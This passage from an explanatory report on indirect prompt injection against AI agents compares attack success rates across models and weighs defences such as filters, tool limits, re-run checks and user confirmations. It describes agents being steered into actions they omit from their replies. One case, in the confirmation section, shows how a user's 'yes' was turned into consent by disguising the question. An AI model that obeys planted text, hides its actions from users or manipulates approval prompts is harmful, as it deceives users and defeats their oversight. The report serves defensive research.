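The results for the standard attack are more worrying, because its designers were not specifically trying to hide it from the user. On every model, at least half of the successful attacks still left no sign in the agent's reply, and on Gemini 2.5 Flash more than four-fifths left none. A user who relies on the agent's own summary will therefore often miss the attack.

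The new attack produced more covert successes on all four models, but mostly because it succeeded more often. The covert share of its successes was clearly higher only on LLaMA-3.3-70B, where it rose from 54% to 73%. On Qwen3-235B it fell from 79% to 65%. Users may still notice an attack that often succeeds. Another known attack succeeded on LLaMA-3.3-70B in 32.1% of runs, almost as often as the new one, but covertly in only 2.6%.

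"Covert" here refers only to the agent's final reply. A user might still see the action on the screen, receive an email about a password change or find money missing later. The tests also stopped after one exchange, and a user who kept talking to the agent might discover the attack. The models tested are now old, but relying on an agent's summary is a weakness with other models too.

A larger public contest included newer models and required attackers to hide what they had done. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models, in 41 scenarios involving tools, coding and computer use. Of these attempts, 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

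These rates depend on the contestants as well as the models. A contestant's failed experiments count toward the total, so a low rate can mean that many attempts were poor. But contestants keep adapting to what the model does, which a fixed list of attacks can't do.

### What developers report about their newest models

The security firm Gray Swan has run contests of this kind repeatedly since late 2025, with the UK's AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several model developers, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The scenarios involve harm that is hard to undo, such as leaked data or unwanted payments. Developers now include results from Gray Swan's tests in their system cards, alongside results from their own.

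The table gives figures from several of these tests. The Claude figures come from Anthropic's publications and press reports on its system cards, and the last two rows come from Gray Swan's public tracker.

| Model | What the attackers targeted | Attempts and safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark, "very strong" attacks | 1, 10 and 100 attempts | 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% |
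| Claude Opus 4.5 | Browser use | Counted per attack, without and with improved safeguards | 8.0% and 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 attempts, no safeguards | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, with extended thinking | 1 and 200 attempts, no safeguards | 17.8% and 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, with extended thinking | 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Coding, tools and screens | 1 and 15 attempts | 0.2% and 2.0% |
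| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan tracker | 15 attacks | 2.3% |
| Nvidia Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan tracker | 15 attacks | 94.3% |

Opus 5, released in July 2026, is the clearest sign of progress. TechFeed describes a test that Anthropic developed with Gray Swan and the two government institutes, using 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked widely. On that test, Opus 4.8 failed 0.5% of the time after one attempt and 5.5% after 15, and Opus 5 cut both rates by more than half. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in a separate browser test with 129 scenarios.

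If the 129 scenarios were a random sample and the true success rate were 2.3%, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no successes, so this result doesn't prove that the risk is zero. It also doesn't contradict Zenity's attacks on Claude in Chrome, because Zenity had reported those to Anthropic by January, before Opus 5 came out.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test in the card. But Anthropic also warns there that in some circumstances Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions.

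Gray Swan's tracker provides an outside measurement of Google's newest models. *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, a UA.News article relaying a TechCrunch report, puts Gemini 4 Argon first on the tracker at 2.3% and Gemini 4 Carbon second at 2.5%, with Claude models close behind. Openly released models were generally more vulnerable than closed ones. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself and controls the conclusions, although it also works with developers on its contests.

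In the same tracker, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of *reward hacking*, at 0.8%. Reward hacking means exploiting gaps in a test to score well without doing the task, so this rate doesn't directly measure how well a model resists injection.

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic highlighted the best result yet on Gray Swan's external injection benchmark. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that independent researchers found the model and its safeguards less effective at blocking injection. They say Anthropic disclosed this decline beneath a reassuring headline. Both results can be true, since a model can improve on one test and get worse on others. The researchers found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, so they don't treat the problem as specific to Anthropic.

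### Figures that look comparable but aren't

Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time in the public contest and 4.7% of the time on a single attempt in Gray Swan's benchmark. The contest's rate is lower because it included every attempt, even bad ones, and counted an attack as successful only if it stayed hidden, whereas the benchmark used attacks already known to be strong.

The results are also easy to confuse because the tests count successes differently. In the browser test of Opus 4.5, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment, and 1.4% of individual attacks succeeded. There may have been about one success in most environments, or nearly all of them may have been in a few. The 63% on Gray Swan's benchmark is the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds. Comparing the two numbers directly would greatly exaggerate the difference between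 the tests.

Attack success rates also depend on safeguards and the kind of work. VentureBeat reports that the card for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, separates the rates by both and shows that the model resisted every attack in a coding test but failed most of the time when operating a screen. Publishing only the coding result would give a misleading impression of an agent that also clicks through websites.

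Even the 2.0% for Opus 5 and the 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon don't show which model is safer. Both figures are for 15 attempts, but they come from different publications, and Gray Swan may have changed the attacks between the two. The tracker ranks Gemini ahead of the Claude models it tested, the opposite of what those two figures suggest. The most reliable comparisons are between models in the same test, such as Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

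Developers may also have seen similar attacks before a test. The organisers of the public contest share successful attacks with the companies whose models were vulnerable to them. This helps the companies fix weaknesses, but a later test built from similar material may partly measure familiarity with those attacks. Holding new contests every few months reduces this problem because people keep inventing new attacks.

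### What repetition does to a small rate

A rate of 1% sounds reassuring until an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p* = 0.01, the chance of at least one success in *n* = 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The chance passes 50% at the 69th attempt. Sending 69 emails costs almost nothing, but if the target's assistant waits for requests, the attack also depends on the user asking it to read them.

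The measured rates rise more slowly than this formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the figures for Claude Opus 4.5, and the reports already mentioned give the others.

| Model and test | One attempt | Later attempts | Measured | Formula predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
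| Opus 4.6, screen use without safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Nearly 100% |
| Opus 4.8, test with 28 scenarios | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Opus 5, test with 28 scenarios | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

For Opus 4.6, the formula gives a success rate of 78.6% by the eighth attempt, but the measured rate was 78.6% after 200 attempts. This is probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. As an extreme example, suppose an attack always succeeds in one of 100 scenarios and never succeeds in the other 99. The average success rate is 1% after one attempt and still 1% after 100 attempts in each scenario, because repeating an attack doesn't help where it has no chance of succeeding.

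If a model recognises a particular trick, an attacker who sends it 100 times may also do little better than one who sends it once. The agent may read several hostile emails from the same inbox together, and one obvious attack could make it less likely to follow the rest. A user who notices the first few attempts can block the sender.

An attacker who learns from failed attempts can succeed more often than the formula predicts. After seeing how the agent responds, they can change the wording or try another channel, so the 50th attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first. Contestants and automated attackers get this feedback, but a stranger emailing someone else's assistant usually doesn't, unless they can practise on their own copy of the same product, as Khan did before he disclosed the flaw in Cline's agent.

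Whether attempts succeed independently matters less when an attacker targets many people once each. The expected number of successes is the same either way, but successes may cluster because users of the same assistant share the same model. An attack might fail against all of them for months and then, after a small change in wording, work against thousands in a day.

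## Defences and how well they have held

Planted text leads to an action only if the assistant reads it, treats it as an instruction and has a tool that can carry it out, and no check stops it. Each defence tries to remove one of these conditions. Developers usually combine several defences, because every one fails in some cases and most interfere with ordinary work.

Zhang and colleagues measured both effects on AgentDojo with agents running on three models. The table gives their results for GPT-4o, averaged over three kinds of attack. A false alarm means the defence intervened in a harmless task.

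| Defence | What it does | Harmless tasks completed | False alarms | Attack success rate | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 78.4% | 0% | 26.2% | 50.4% |
| Repeat Prompt | Restates the user's request around the outside content | 84.5% | 0% | 18.6% | 65.2% |
| DeBERTa detector | Scans tool results for planted text | 41.2% | 64.9% | 9.8% | 27.2% |
| Tool Filter | Allows only the tools on a list | 72.2% | 17.5% | 5.6% | 57.9% |
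| IPIGuard | Holds the agent to a graph of connected tool calls | 71.1% | 44.3% | 5.3% | 63.3% |
| MELON | Re-runs the agent with part of its input masked | 56.7% | 23.7% | 1.0% | 30.3% |
| AgentSentry | Re-runs the agent with planted commands removed | 76.3% | 2.1% | 0% | 74.1% |

Zhang and colleagues designed AgentSentry, so they had a reason to want it to do best. The attacks were well known and had not been adapted to each defence, and GPT-4o is now an old model. The table is more useful for comparing kinds of defence than for predicting how well a current product would do.

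### Reading less

An assistant can't obey text it never sees, but tools often return more text than the task needs. Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, give the example of an agent that needs someone's email address. A contact lookup may also return a phone number, a description and comments, and an attacker can plant text in any of the free-text fields.

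In one design, the agent specifies before each tool call what data the result should contain, in what format and within what limits. When the result arrives, a model extracts the data that fits and passes only that to the agent. This should filter out a planted command, because it doesn't fit the format of, say, a date or an email address.

This doesn't help when the user wants a summary of an email, because the task needs the whole text. For long texts, Yu and colleagues add a second check. The system gives the text to a model and tests whether the model responds with a tool call. If it does, the system either rejects the text or removes the passage that triggered the call.

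With both checks, fewer than 1% of attacks in AgentDojo succeeded on average, and the agents still completed a moderate share of their tasks. Yu and colleagues also divided the attack success rate by the share of tasks completed under attack, which penalises a defence that is safe only because the agent does nothing. Their method allowed between 0.2 and 1 successful attacks per 100 completed tasks, compared with 3 to 6 for Tool Filter, the next best defence they tested.

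The attacks in that test were simple, and cleverer ones could get past the method in two ways. A false bank account number has the same format as a real one, so it would pass the first check. The second check looks only for tool calls, so it would miss text that only changes what the assistant tells the user. It could also reject a genuine IT department email with set-up steps the user wanted the assistant to follow.

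### Filters and reminders

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes five layers of protection around Gemini, two of which are meant to keep it from following instructions in the content it reads. One uses *content classifiers* (models trained to recognise malicious instructions) to scan the emails or files a user asks about. Depending on how much of the material looks hostile, the system blocks the answer, leaves out the hostile parts or answers normally. The other surrounds the content with reminders to stick to the user's task. Separately, Google trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of attacks.

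The post doesn't report how many attacks each layer stops. The 99.9% it cites is the share of spam, phishing and malware that Gmail blocks. Tests of similar methods suggest that reminders are easy to add but weak. Repeat Prompt, the closest equivalent in the table, cut the attack success rate by less than a third. It also helped the agent finish more harmless tasks, so there is little reason not to use it. Marking where outside content begins and ends didn't help GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded 27.3% of the time with the markers and 26.2% without them.

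Detectors can stop more attacks, but they can also disrupt a lot of legitimate work. The DeBERTa detector raised false alarms in nearly two-thirds of the harmless tasks. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports a similar problem in another test on AgentDojo, where a detector cut the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed under attack from 60.9% to 32.0%.

That paper also points out a flaw in the benchmark. In one case the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the planted text has replaced the bill's contents, so no agent could finish the task. The flaw affects runs with and without the detector, so it probably doesn't explain the drop, but it means some tasks in such tests go unfinished through no fault of the agent.

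A detector that works well in one setting may be useless in another. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a detector called PIGuard barely affected harmless tasks in AgentDojo, where the agent completed 71% of them with it and 73% without. In the web benchmark WASP, it cut the completion rate for harmless tasks from 99% to 8%. Short planted passages are also easy to miss in long documents. When a small model summarised government reports, one kind of planted text succeeded 86% of the time, with or without a detector called PromptGuard.

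Google's classifiers may be much better than these public ones. Google says the improved version stopped the notification attacks, though Miggo's calendar attack got past Google's detection. Gavish (2026) explains how the company updates its defences in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*. Staff collect attacks from their own testers, automated tools, outside researchers and public reports, then generate variants of each, train the classifiers on some of them and hold back the rest for testing.

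Google measures what a defence contributes by running simulated attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with the defence on and then off. This is the right comparison, but Gavish reports only that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often and that its ordinary work hasn't suffered. Outsiders can't tell whether the success rate fell from 10% to 1% or only to 9%.

### OpenAI's automated attacker

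A developer can also train the agent against attacks that outsiders haven't thought of yet. OpenAI trained its automated attacker for Atlas with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own successes and failures.

OpenAI's attacker can test a draft before settling on an attack. A simulator runs the browser agent against the draft and returns all of the agent's actions and its reasoning. The attacker can then revise the draft and test it again, as many times as its budget allows. OpenAI doesn't show users the full reasoning, so its attacker has information that criminals lack.

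The attacker found ways to lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, including strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports. OpenAI used the successful attacks to train a new version of the agent, which all Atlas users had received by 22 December 2025. It also used records of the attacks to improve its monitoring and the agent's safety instructions.

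BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* reports that, after the update, the agent spotted the email that had previously made it send the user's resignation, and warned the user. The agent had trained on this attack, so stopping it is the least one would expect. A spokesperson declined to say whether successful injections had measurably fallen. Rami McCarthy, a researcher at the security firm Wiz, says in the article that reinforcement learning is a way to keep adapting to attackers but only part of the picture.

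Zenity reported its attacks on Atlas the following month, though some of that work may have begun before the update. The attacks suggest that the automated search left gaps that a small team could find. They don't show that the training was useless, since nobody outside OpenAI can count the attacks it prevented.

### Limiting tools and fixing the plan

A filter has to recognise an attack, while a limit on tools works even if the agent has been completely fooled. The simplest limit is a list of allowed tools. Tool Filter has a model choose which tools the user's task needs, and the agent can't use any others.

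How well Tool Filter works depends heavily on the model. With GPT-4o, it cut the attack success rate from 26.2% to 5.6% and lowered the share of harmless tasks completed by about six percentage points. With Qwen3-Max, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 6.2% of harmless tasks, down from 85.6%, because its list of allowed tools left out ones it needed. Even a perfect list can't stop attacks that use a tool the task requires. For example, an agent that has to send an email can also send one the attacker wants.

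Stricter designs fix the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Tuesday's minutes to an address she types into the request. A planner that has seen only this request produces a plan with two steps, fetching the minutes and sending them to that address. A command planted in the minutes can't add a step that deletes files, because the plan is already fixed when the agent reads them.

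An attacker might still use the planted text to try to change the recipient. To prevent this, the system can label every value with its source and check the labels before each call, as CaMeL does in Debenedetti and colleagues' *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. CaMeL's email policy, as Wang and colleagues quote it, requires that recipients "must come from the user" and that they all be allowed to read the message and its attachments. An address from the minutes would fail this check however convincing the surrounding text was.

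IPIGuard maps which tool calls depend on which others and restricts the agent to that structure. With Qwen3-Max, it reduced the attack success rate from 33.2% to 8.8%, but the share of harmless tasks completed also fell, from 85.6% to 77.3%. It interfered in 39% of the harmless tasks, though the agent often finished them anyway.

IPIGuard was weakest against planted text that looked like tool documentation. With Qwen3-Max, these attacks succeeded 16.4% of the time, compared with about 5% for each of the other two kinds of attack. Such text can mislead an agent without taking it outside the permitted structure. CaMeL enforces its policies in code, so its results could be quite different.

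Google uses limits of this sort too. By April 2026 it had put its rules for tool calls, web addresses and the order in which tools may run into a central *policy engine*. Staff can change a setting there faster than they can retrain a model, which helps when a new attack appears. But a quick fix may block only the version of the attack that Google has already seen.

### Comparing runs with and without the outside content

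Nassi and colleagues propose a check they call A/B testing, based on the idea that an action caused by planted text should not occur when that text is removed. The system runs the request once with the outside content and once without it. If Gemini would start a different component or app in the two runs, the system asks the user to confirm.

This crude comparison would raise many false alarms, because legitimate actions often depend on outside content. An agent can't pay a bill without reading the amount, so every bill payment would differ between the two runs. AgentSentry deals with this by removing only the passages that seem to give the agent orders, which leaves the amount on the bill in place.

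In one test, a user asked an agent to help arrange a lunch, and a calendar entry contained planted text about the user's email. The agent first proposed looking up a contact and then creating the event. It made both proposals again when AgentSentry re-ran those steps without the planted text, so AgentSentry allowed them. Next, the agent proposed reading the user's unread email. It didn't propose this in the re-run, so AgentSentry blocked the action and let the agent finish booking the lunch from the cleaned entry. No tool calls take effect during these re-runs.

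None of the 949 attacks on each model succeeded. If the cases were a random sample of such attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.39%. The full system, which lets the agent continue after an alarm, completed 92.3% of the user's office tasks under attack, compared with 55.4% for a version that stopped at each alarm.

The defence makes the assistant slower and more expensive to use. On harmless tasks, the average run took 38 seconds instead of 17 and used two and a half times as many tokens. A wait that long may be fine for an agent that works in the background, but it would be irritating in a voice assistant.

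AgentSentry did less well when planted text took effect only after many steps or was spread over several sources. In a separate test of such cases, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded, and AgentSentry interfered with 9 of 96 harmless tasks. Zhang and colleagues also wrote attacks aimed at their own defence. Of the 19 that worked on an undefended agent, two also succeeded against AgentSentry. Both stated a false recipient as a plain fact, so there was no command for AgentSentry to remove. A rule like CaMeL's, which checks where the address came from, might have caught them.

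### Checking links

Some of Google's checks apply only to web addresses. Gemini won't load images from outside addresses, because the request can carry private data to whoever runs the server. It also compares links with Google's Safe Browsing list and removes suspicious ones from its answers. If a user asks for a summary of an email thread that contains a dangerous link, the summary includes a notice that a link was removed.

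Yair's redirect to Zoom got past a version of this check. A reputation list rates a site by its past behaviour, and SafeBreach says that almost any site can get a good rating by serving harmless pages for a while. Gemini therefore can't use the list to determine what a link will do when the phone opens it. Google could fix this by checking where a redirect leads, or by asking the user before a link opens another app.

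### Asking the user

A confirmation step can stop an attack after every other defence has failed. In Google's example, a user asks Gemini to delete all of Saturday's events, and Gemini shows the three it finds and waits for approval. After the calendar study, Google extended confirmations to risky operations that involve Workspace data, several apps or home devices.

These checks stop many attacks, including the technique from the calendar study when Yair retried it. A planted command to open the window could now work only if Gemini asked a question that the user's "yes" would answer.

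He concluded from trial and error that Google's software compared the user's last reply with Gemini's last message to see whether "yes" made sense as permission. To get round this check, he got Gemini to put the real question next to a harmless one, in a form that the user was unlikely to notice or understand. When the user answered the harmless question, the software counted the answer as consent to open the window.

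This worked because Gemini wrote the question under the influence of the attacker's text. Ordinary software could instead build the question from the tool call, so that the user always sees the device's name and what is about to happen to it. An attacker would find the action much harder to disguise from someone looking at the screen. This wouldn't help a driver, so a voice assistant might do better to postpone risky actions until the user can look.

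How well a limit holds also depends on whether the model or ordinary code enforces it. Nolan describes a "Watch mode" in Atlas that required the user's explicit approval before the agent sent a message or made a payment. Zenity still got Atlas to message all of a user's WhatsApp contacts, because the approval rule relied on the model's judgement. The limit on Amazon's purchase button, which seems to have been enforced by ordinary code, held every time.

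Even a clear approval request fails if the user approves it without reading. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assistant asks for approval 30 times a week and one request a year results from an attack. The user would approve about 1,559 harmless requests for each hostile one, and few people could stay alert for that long. OpenAI advises users to stop and check that both the action and the information it shares are right. This is good advice, but it is hard to follow with so many requests.

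The cases in this field fit the idea that people approve requests by habit, but they are anecdotes and don't show how often this happens. Weizman's remark that everyone clicks "Trust" is a researcher's impression, and in his Cursor demonstration the developer needed only one keypress to approve the hostile command. Developers should at least treat each confirmation as a burden on the user and reserve confirmations for actions that could do real damage.

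### An estimate of what defences could achieve

Nassi and colleagues estimated how much a good set of defences would help, using the six-factor likelihood score from their risk ratings, where a higher number means an easier attack. They assumed the developer had installed five defences together: separation between components, simple checks on inputs and outputs, A/B testing, limits on one tool call triggering another, and required confirmation when an operation involves outside data.

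| Factor | Without the defences | With the defences |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 (a laptop or phone) | 1 (a cluster of GPUs, the chips used to run AI models) |
| Expertise | 2 (a computer science graduate) | 1 (someone with PhD-level AI skills) |
| Window of opportunity | 3 (any time) | 3 (any time) |
| Knowledge | 2 (the user's email address) | 0 (how the defences work inside) |
| Preparation | 3 (less than a day) | 0 (several months) |
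| What the user must do | 2 (something they do often) | 2 (something they do often) |
| Average | 15 / 6 = 2.5, "very likely" | 7 / 6 = 1.17, "unlikely" |

Combined with the impact scores, the second column brings every risk in the paper down to medium or lower. But the margin is narrow, because "unlikely" ends at 1.2. If the attacker needed an ordinary graduate's skills instead of a PhD's, the average would be 8 / 6 = 1.33, or "moderately likely". The six scenarios the paper leaves at medium, including the Zoom call and the open windows, would then return to high.

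The paper doesn't test the defences, so the numbers in the second column are the researchers' estimates of what an attacker would need. The researchers imagined an attacker with a GPU cluster and inside knowledge of the defences, who spends months looking for a new way to encode the hostile text.

On 17 August 2025, the month in which the team presented the study, one of its authors reported that he had got past Google's new defences by other means. Yair worked by trial and error from the outside, which The Hacker News calls black-box testing, and his published account mentions no GPU cluster. A rough score for his attack can be strict about the two doubtful factors. Count him as a top expert (1) who needed up to a year (0), although he probably took far less time. His equipment was ordinary (3), he could send a message at any time (3), he needed only a way to contact the user (2), and people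 often ask for their notifications (2). The average is

(1 + 0 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 2) / 6 = 1.83,

which the scheme calls "likely".

This doesn't refute the estimate, because Yair faced a different set of defences. The paper's abstract refers to risk after "deployed mitigations", but the calculation covers the five defences the authors proposed, which only partly overlapped with Google's. A/B testing might well have flagged his attack, since Gemini would have had no reason to open a window without the hostile notification.

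But the proposed defences share the weakness he exploited, because A/B testing, the limit on tool calls and the rule on outside data can all end in a request for the user's approval. If Gemini had asked for that approval in conversation, as it did in his tests, an attacker might have been able to disguise the request too.

The episode is better evidence against the researchers' estimation method. They scored the one route they had thought of, but a real attacker takes whichever route is easiest. Yair knew the product and the earlier attacks unusually well, so his success doesn't mean anyone could have done it. Still, a developer who wants to know how hard a defence is to break will learn more from paying skilled people to try than from a table like this one.

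### What users can switch off

As of June 2026, Android users have two ways to stop Gemini from reading their notifications, according to The Hacker News. They can open Gemini's list of connected apps and disconnect Utilities there, or they can go to Android's own settings and withdraw the permission that lets the Google app read and answer notifications.

Turning off the permission stops hostile text from reaching Gemini through notifications, but Gemini can still open websites and apps if the text arrives by another route, such as a calendar invitation. Disconnecting Utilities should remove that ability as well, since Utilities is the component that operates the phone. The user can then no longer ask Gemini to open an app or read out messages in the car.

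Users can also set Google Calendar to add invitations only from known senders. According to Nassi and colleagues, Google warns that this setting may reveal to senders that they are not in the user's contacts, which could deter some users. For browser agents, OpenAI recommends working without logins where the task allows it, or signing in only to the sites the task needs. An agent comparing hotel prices, for example, does not need access to the user's email.

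Nassi and colleagues recommend that users switch off every component they don't need, but they left this advice out of their risk estimate. They argue that most people are not security experts and may not understand what they are allowing. They also think that good security should make a feature safe to use instead of turning it off.

### Notices and undo buttons

When prevention fails, users can limit the damage only if they find out what happened. Google shows users a notice, with a link to a help page, when Gemini has blocked suspicious content. Users can learn from the notice that somebody may be targeting them, but these notices don't cover attacks that Google missed.

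Nassi and colleagues want assistants to report every action they carry out and offer a button to reverse it. If the assistant opens the windows, for instance, the notice would include a button to close them. The software that runs the tool call should write this notice, because the model's summary may omit the action, as it did after most of the successful standard attacks in Lee and colleagues' tests. The notice would also help users whose agent exceeded its instructions without any attacker involved.

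An undo button works well for a deleted meeting or an email moved to the trash, provided that the software keeps a copy. It can close a house window that the assistant opened, but it can't recover anything stolen in the meantime. It also can't take back a location that the phone has already revealed or video already sent over Zoom.

Developers could have assistants ask for approval only before irreversible actions. An assistant could archive an email without asking, for example, as long as it showed a notice and an undo button. Users would then see fewer approval requests and might read them more carefully.

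A short delay can make some other actions reversible too. Nassi and colleagues suggest a countdown with a cancel button for certain operations, as a last resort. Someone holding the phone would have time to stop a Zoom call before it starts, but the countdown would do little for a user who is driving or asleep. For a sleeping user, the software could hold outgoing messages until morning.
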